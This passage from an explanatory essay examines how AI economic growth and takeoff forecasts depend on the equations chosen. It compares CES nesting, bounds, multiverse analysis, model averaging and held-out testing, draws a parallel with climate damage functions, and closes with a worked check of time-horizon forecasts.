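Potlogea and Ho took the mismatch as some evidence that the world was investing too little, but accepted that investors might see something important that GATE leaves out. The second explanation deserves more weight than they gave it, because this is one of the few places where the model's output can be checked against current data, and the prediction was far off under every setting they reported. They concluded that it is hard to justify confidence either that explosive growth will happen or that it is impossible, and that forecasters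 should become somewhat more optimistic about growth.

### A starting point for argument

The GATE paper acknowledges that sensitivity analyses "cannot fully address deeper structural limitations". One economist who refereed it recommended publication but doubted that a single, constant σ could describe how people and AI work together. For example, AI that does routine work may make experienced professionals more valuable at first and later replace or supervise them. The referee suspected that many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold if σ changed over time or varied widely across the economy. The referee also asked what would happen if software efficiency followed an S-curve that had only looked exponential so far.

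The same referee still saw great value in writing down functional forms, because it gives people a definite starting point for debate. The history of the Full Takeoff Model supports this, since its critic could find the seventh-root rule and test an alternative only because Davidson had published his equations and code.

Epoch's model and Davidson's don't provide independent evidence for a fast takeoff, because Epoch took the idea of a FLOP gap from Davidson, and both models make automation depend on effective compute and treat tasks as complements. The AI Futures Model makes a different structural choice, with doublings that get shorter. Davidson's reviewer suggested testing the model's structure by starting it in 2012 and comparing its predictions with the next ten years of AI progress, though Davidson had probably chosen some parameters to fit that period. Sensitivity tests can show that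 the FLOP gap matters more than most other inputs if the model is right, but they don't show whether the model is right.

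## Testing conclusions across different equations

Monte Carlo draws and Sobol indices show how results depend on parameter values within a fixed equation. To test the equation, a modeller has to change it and repeat the calculation. Whitfill and Wu did this with two definitions of research input and got opposite answers. Economists and statisticians have several more systematic ways of testing equations, but each misses something.

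### Putting rival equations inside a larger one

A nested model contains rival equations as special cases, just as the CES function contains Cobb-Douglas. The modeller moves a parameter from one case towards another and looks for where the conclusion changes.

Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, applies this to a model of AI, longer lives and birth rates. Output is

Y = K^α · [H^ρ + (φ · a)^ρ]^((1−α)/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

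K is physical capital, H is hours worked, a is AI capital, φ is its productivity, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI. In several earlier models, labour and AI are perfect substitutes, which is the limit of this equation as σ goes to infinity.

If AI earns a share s of the combined income of labour and AI, 1% more AI changes the wage by

(1 − α) · s − ρ · s percent.

The first term is the rise in output per worker and the second is the fall in labour's share of income. With the baseline values of α = 0.33, σ = 2 and s = 0.206, 10% more AI raises output by 1.4% and the wage by 0.35%.

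Yango's claim that only perfect substitution overturns this result holds only for the three published forms the paper compares at that point. In the paper's own general equation, any σ above 1/α, or about 3, makes wages fall. Higher wages lead households to have slightly more children. In the simulations, this response fades to almost nothing as σ rises, although Yango also describes it as reversing.

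Yango then loosens another part of the equation, the Cobb-Douglas link between physical capital and everything else. With a CES link that has its own elasticity σ_o, more AI raises wages only if

σ < σ_o / (physical capital's share of income).

The table gives the approximate change in the wage from 10% more AI, with income shares held at their baseline values.

| σ between labour and AI | σ_o = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | σ_o = 0.5 |
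|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.4% | +0.7% |
| 2 | +0.35% | −0.33% |
| 4 | −0.16% | −0.84% |
| No limit | −0.7% | −1.4% |

Wages fall if σ is more than about three times σ_o. At the baseline σ of 2, they fall if σ_o is below about 0.67. Most of the estimates of capital–labour substitution that Yango cites are between 0.4 and 0.7, so the baseline result is less robust than the paper suggests. But Yango also uses these estimates to argue that σ is probably well below 2, and if both elasticities are 0.5, wages clearly rise. Yango acknowledges that there are few direct estimates of substitution between labour and AI.

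Even the right pair of elasticities determines the sign of AI's effect on wages only for a small change in AI. Suppose σ is 1.2 and σ_o is 0.5. More AI raises wages at first, because σ is below 0.5/0.33, or about 1.5. But if physical capital stays fixed, its share of income rises from 33% as AI accumulates. Once the combined supply of labour and AI has grown by 45%, capital's share passes 42% and further AI lowers wages.

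Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, use nesting to check a model of inequality. Some workers do tasks that AI can take over, others are needed to build AI, and a third group does neither. As AI improves, the wages of replaceable workers fall and the wages of AI builders rise faster than GDP. When Jackson and Kanik replace the Cobb-Douglas function for producing AI with a CES function, builders' wages relative to those of replaceable workers become

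[(A^(1−σ) − a_S^σ) / a_C^σ]^(1/(1−σ)).

A is the productivity of AI production, a_S and a_C are the weights of replaceable workers and builders in it, and σ is the elasticity between those two groups. The ratio rises with A for every σ, so the value of σ doesn't change the direction of any effect. Jackson and Kanik add that σ does change the range of productivity over which firms switch to AI.

It also changes how unequal wages become. Suppose both groups are equally large and have equal weights in both sectors, and final goods remain Cobb-Douglas. Firms then start using AI when A reaches 2, at which point both groups earn the same wage. The wage gap widens until every replaceable worker has moved into AI production, and then stays constant.

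| σ in AI production | A when the move is complete | Builders' wage relative to replaceable workers' |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The direction of the result is the same in every version, but its size varies almost threefold. However, every version assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for the replaceable workers in final production, which ties their wage to the price of AI while firms are switching. Yango's results suggest that changing this assumption would be most likely to reverse the conclusion. A nested model can only test the assumptions it relaxes, and the CES test keeps this one, so it can't show whether the conclusion depends on it.

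### Conclusions that hold for many equations

Some results need no specific equation. Restrepo's ceiling on wages, for example, holds for a wide family of production functions with constant returns.

Bounds work in a similar way. Suppose an input earns a third of income today, and assume only that adding more of it, with other inputs fixed, never lowers output and has diminishing returns. A 10% increase then multiplies output by between 1 and 1.033. A curve with diminishing returns never rises above its tangent, and perfect substitutes follow the tangent exactly, so they give the upper limit. For a thousandfold increase, the range is 1 to 334. The bound still holds that far from the data, but it excludes very little.

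Extra assumptions make a bound tighter. Jones and Tonetti calculate a minimum for how much faster machines have improved at their tasks than people have at theirs. For US private business since 1950, the calculation has four steps:

- Productivity per worker, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year.
- Part of that growth came from concentrating workers on fewer tasks. Machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, which with σ = 0.3 contributed at least 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 points.
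- People getting better at their tasks and all other general improvements therefore contributed at most −0.1% a year.
- Total factor productivity, the output growth that more capital and labour cannot explain, rose by 1.2% a year. Machines' lead counts only in proportion to capital's 35% share of income, so it must have been at least 1.3/0.35, or about 3.6 points a year with unrounded data.

Unlike Jones and Tonetti's forecasts, this calculation doesn't require the curve that ranks tasks by difficulty. But it assumes that newly automated tasks used at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks left to people. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find hard is often easy for machines, and vice versa. Firms would then first automate tasks where human work is slow and expensive.

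If newly automated tasks used only half as much labour as the average, the bound would fall to about 0.1 points, because this has the same effect as halving the measured rate of automation. The bound still relies on a CES function, and is 2.2 points if σ is 0.1 and 6.2 if σ is 0.5. The abstract circulated in February 2026 gave a slightly different version of the gap as 5 points or more across sectors, compared with 3 in the March draft.

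### Reporting every defensible version

Psychologists face a related problem because they can analyse the same data in many ways. Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency*, proposed a multiverse analysis, which repeats a study under every reasonable combination of choices. They re-examined a study of 275 women that linked religiosity to fertility and relationship status. Researchers could define the fertile days in five ways, estimate the next period in two, and classify relationships in three. They could also apply two rules for excluding women, one with three options and the other with two. These choices give 180 combinations, of which 120 are consistent.

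The original analysis found a significant effect, with a p-value of 0.012. Steegen et al. found a significant effect in only 7 of the 120 versions. If there were no effect, we would still expect about six to be significant at the usual 5% threshold.

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) sets out a similar method. Researchers list the specifications that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant, plot all the results on one graph, and test them jointly. The published version, *Specification curve analysis* (2020), applies the method to three findings about distinctively Black names and hurricane names. One finding was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

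AI forecasters could also test their conclusions across different equations. For example, in the model of a software intelligence explosion, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, growth accelerates without limit if the exponent p is above 1.

| What research needs | Experiments always need as much compute | Better algorithms make experiments cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Labour and compute, Cobb-Douglas, labour's share 70% | 0.92 | 1.1 |
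| Labour and compute, Cobb-Douglas, labour's share one-third | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Labour and compute, CES with σ below 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

In the right-hand column, experiments get cheaper as fast as AI researchers do, so p is the same in every row. A forecaster who wants to narrow the range should therefore find out whether experiments get cheaper before estimating σ.

The share of specifications in the table that produce an explosion is not the probability of one. The labour-only row counts as one specification, so four of the seven distinct versions produce an explosion. Leaving out both Cobb-Douglas rows would change that to two of three. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman discuss the "illusion of probability", in which readers take the most frequent result to be the most likely one. An alternative is to treat any result from a justified specification as possible,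 but they note that this rarely appeals to authors who want a clear finding.

Researchers who disagree about a result can also disagree about which specifications are justified. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams who used the same three datasets on teenagers. Orben and Przybylski found only a small association between digital technology and wellbeing. Twenge and colleagues disputed some of their choices, ran their own specification curve and found a substantial negative association for girls who use social media. The teams were partly answering different questions, and combining answers to different questions makes results look more uncertain than they are. A table of AI growth forecasts would have this problem if it mixed forecasts of real GDP with forecasts of utility.

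Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, ask when the options are arbitrary and when one of them is better justified. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) warns that researchers can still add or omit versions of an analysis selectively, and proposes collecting the options from many people. That would help with choices someone has already thought of, but less with AI, where the right equation may describe something nobody has seen yet.

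### Averaging over models

Model averaging combines the forecasts of several equations into one by giving each equation a weight. In the Bayesian version, an equation's weight is its prior probability multiplied by how well it predicted the data, rescaled so that the weights add up to one.

Data from a narrow range barely change these weights. Suppose a forecaster gives equal prior weight to perfect substitutes and to a CES function with σ = 0.3. An input that earns a third of income rises by 10%, and measured output rises by 3.3%, as perfect substitution predicts. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of one percentage point, the weight on perfect substitutes rises only to 51%, and the weight on the CES function falls to 49%.

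If the input increases a thousandfold, one equation predicts that output will be 334 times its original level, and the other predicts 1.19 times. Their weighted average is about 172, and nearly all of it comes from the first equation. Adding Cobb-Douglas on equal terms lowers the average to about 117, although the data have not changed.

Averaging time horizons across models is useless when one model has a finite-time singularity. If that model's horizon reaches infinity in month 40, giving it even a 1% weight makes the average infinite from then on. Forecasters can avoid this by averaging the probability that an event happens by a given date. The timelines model for *AI 2027* used roughly this method, with weights based on judgement.

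### Predicting data the model has not seen

A more demanding test is to fit each equation to some of the data and see how well it predicts the rest. This penalises equations that fit the past only because they have many adjustable numbers. METR, Nguyen and Fithian, and Moss all used held-out data to compare models of time horizons.

If the held-out points are scattered among the fitted ones, though, the test only measures how well a model fills gaps between them. Moss's four trends did about equally well even though one levelled off. Forecasters learn more by holding out the most recent data. The exponential trend and the shrinking-doubling curve that both start with a four-month doubling differ by about 30% after one year and more than sixfold after two, so a forecaster who fitted both to the first year could probably tell them apart using the second. But METR's tasks are too short to measure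 horizons that long reliably.

Economists have even less data to hold out for testing. Computing power is one of the few inputs that has become far more plentiful, and its falling share of income is consistent with both a low elasticity of substitution (σ) and a σ close to 1.

### How climate economists handled the same problem

Climate economists have argued for years about an equation of this kind. The damage function gives the share of world output lost at each level of warming. William Nordhaus, whose DICE model is one of the best known in the field, makes the damage depend on the square of the temperature rise T. In one version,

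share of output lost = 1 − 1/[1 + (T/20.46)²].

In *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (2012), Martin Weitzman added the term (T/6.081)^6.754 inside the square brackets. He chose it so that 6°C of warming would halve output.

| Warming | Nordhaus | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2.5°C | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 4°C | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 6°C | 8% | 50% |

No plausible measurement at 1°C could tell these curves apart. Weitzman's figure for 6°C was a judgement, so his function is better seen as an example of a curve consistent with the data than as a rival estimate.

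*The GDP-Temperature Relationship* (Newell, Prest and Sexton, 2021) estimated 800 versions of the link between temperature and GDP and tested them on held-out data. Many predicted about equally well, including some in which temperature had no effect. When temperature affected the growth rate of GDP, the projected effects on GDP in 2100 ranged from a loss of 84% to a gain of 359%. When it affected only the level of GDP, losses centred on 1–3%. The projections therefore depended far more on whether the effect accumulated over time than on the exact shape of the curve.

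The US government has also averaged across models. In 2010, it put a price on the damage from carbon dioxide by giving equal weight to three models, including Nordhaus's DICE. In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency gave equal weight to three newer sets of damage estimates. The 2023 version of DICE raised the loss at 3°C of warming from about 2% of output to 3%, but still assumed that damage rises with the square of warming.

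None of this established what happens at 6°C of warming, because nobody has observed an economy in a world that warm. Policymakers can partly avoid the question by trying to keep warming in the range where the curves agree, which is close to Weitzman's argument for treating emission cuts as insurance. Forecasters of full automation can't stay within the observed range, because the event they want to describe lies outside it.

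### Checking a published AI forecast

A reader can apply a simplified version of these tests to a single forecast:

1. Find the equation that carries the result. It is usually the one that connects observed data to the unobserved period or level.
2. Replace it with another form that matches the same data about as well, including current growth rates and income shares where these matter. Leave everything else unchanged.
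3. Recalculate, and record whether the sign of the result changes, only its size, or only its date.
4. Note what all the versions still have in common, since the comparison has not tested that.

Suppose a forecast starts from a time horizon of 12 hours and assumes it will double every four months. This exponential trend is the equation to replace. The table below shows how long the horizon takes to reach a month of human work (167 hours) and Moss's 125-year threshold for automated coding. In the first three rows, the next doubling takes four months, and the rows differ after that. The last row is an S-curve.

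| Shape of the trend | One month of work | 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 13 months | 31 months |
| Every doubling takes the same time | 15 months | 57 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time | 17 months | 117 months |
| Growth levels off at 100 hours | Never | Never |

If horizons keep growing, the shape of the trend moves the date of the one-month milestone by only about two months in either direction, but the date of the 125-year milestone differs by more than seven years between the fastest and slowest continuing trends. A forecaster could reasonably publish a date for the one-month milestone if they state the assumption that horizons do not level off. A single date for the 125-year milestone would mostly reflect the forecaster's choice of curve.
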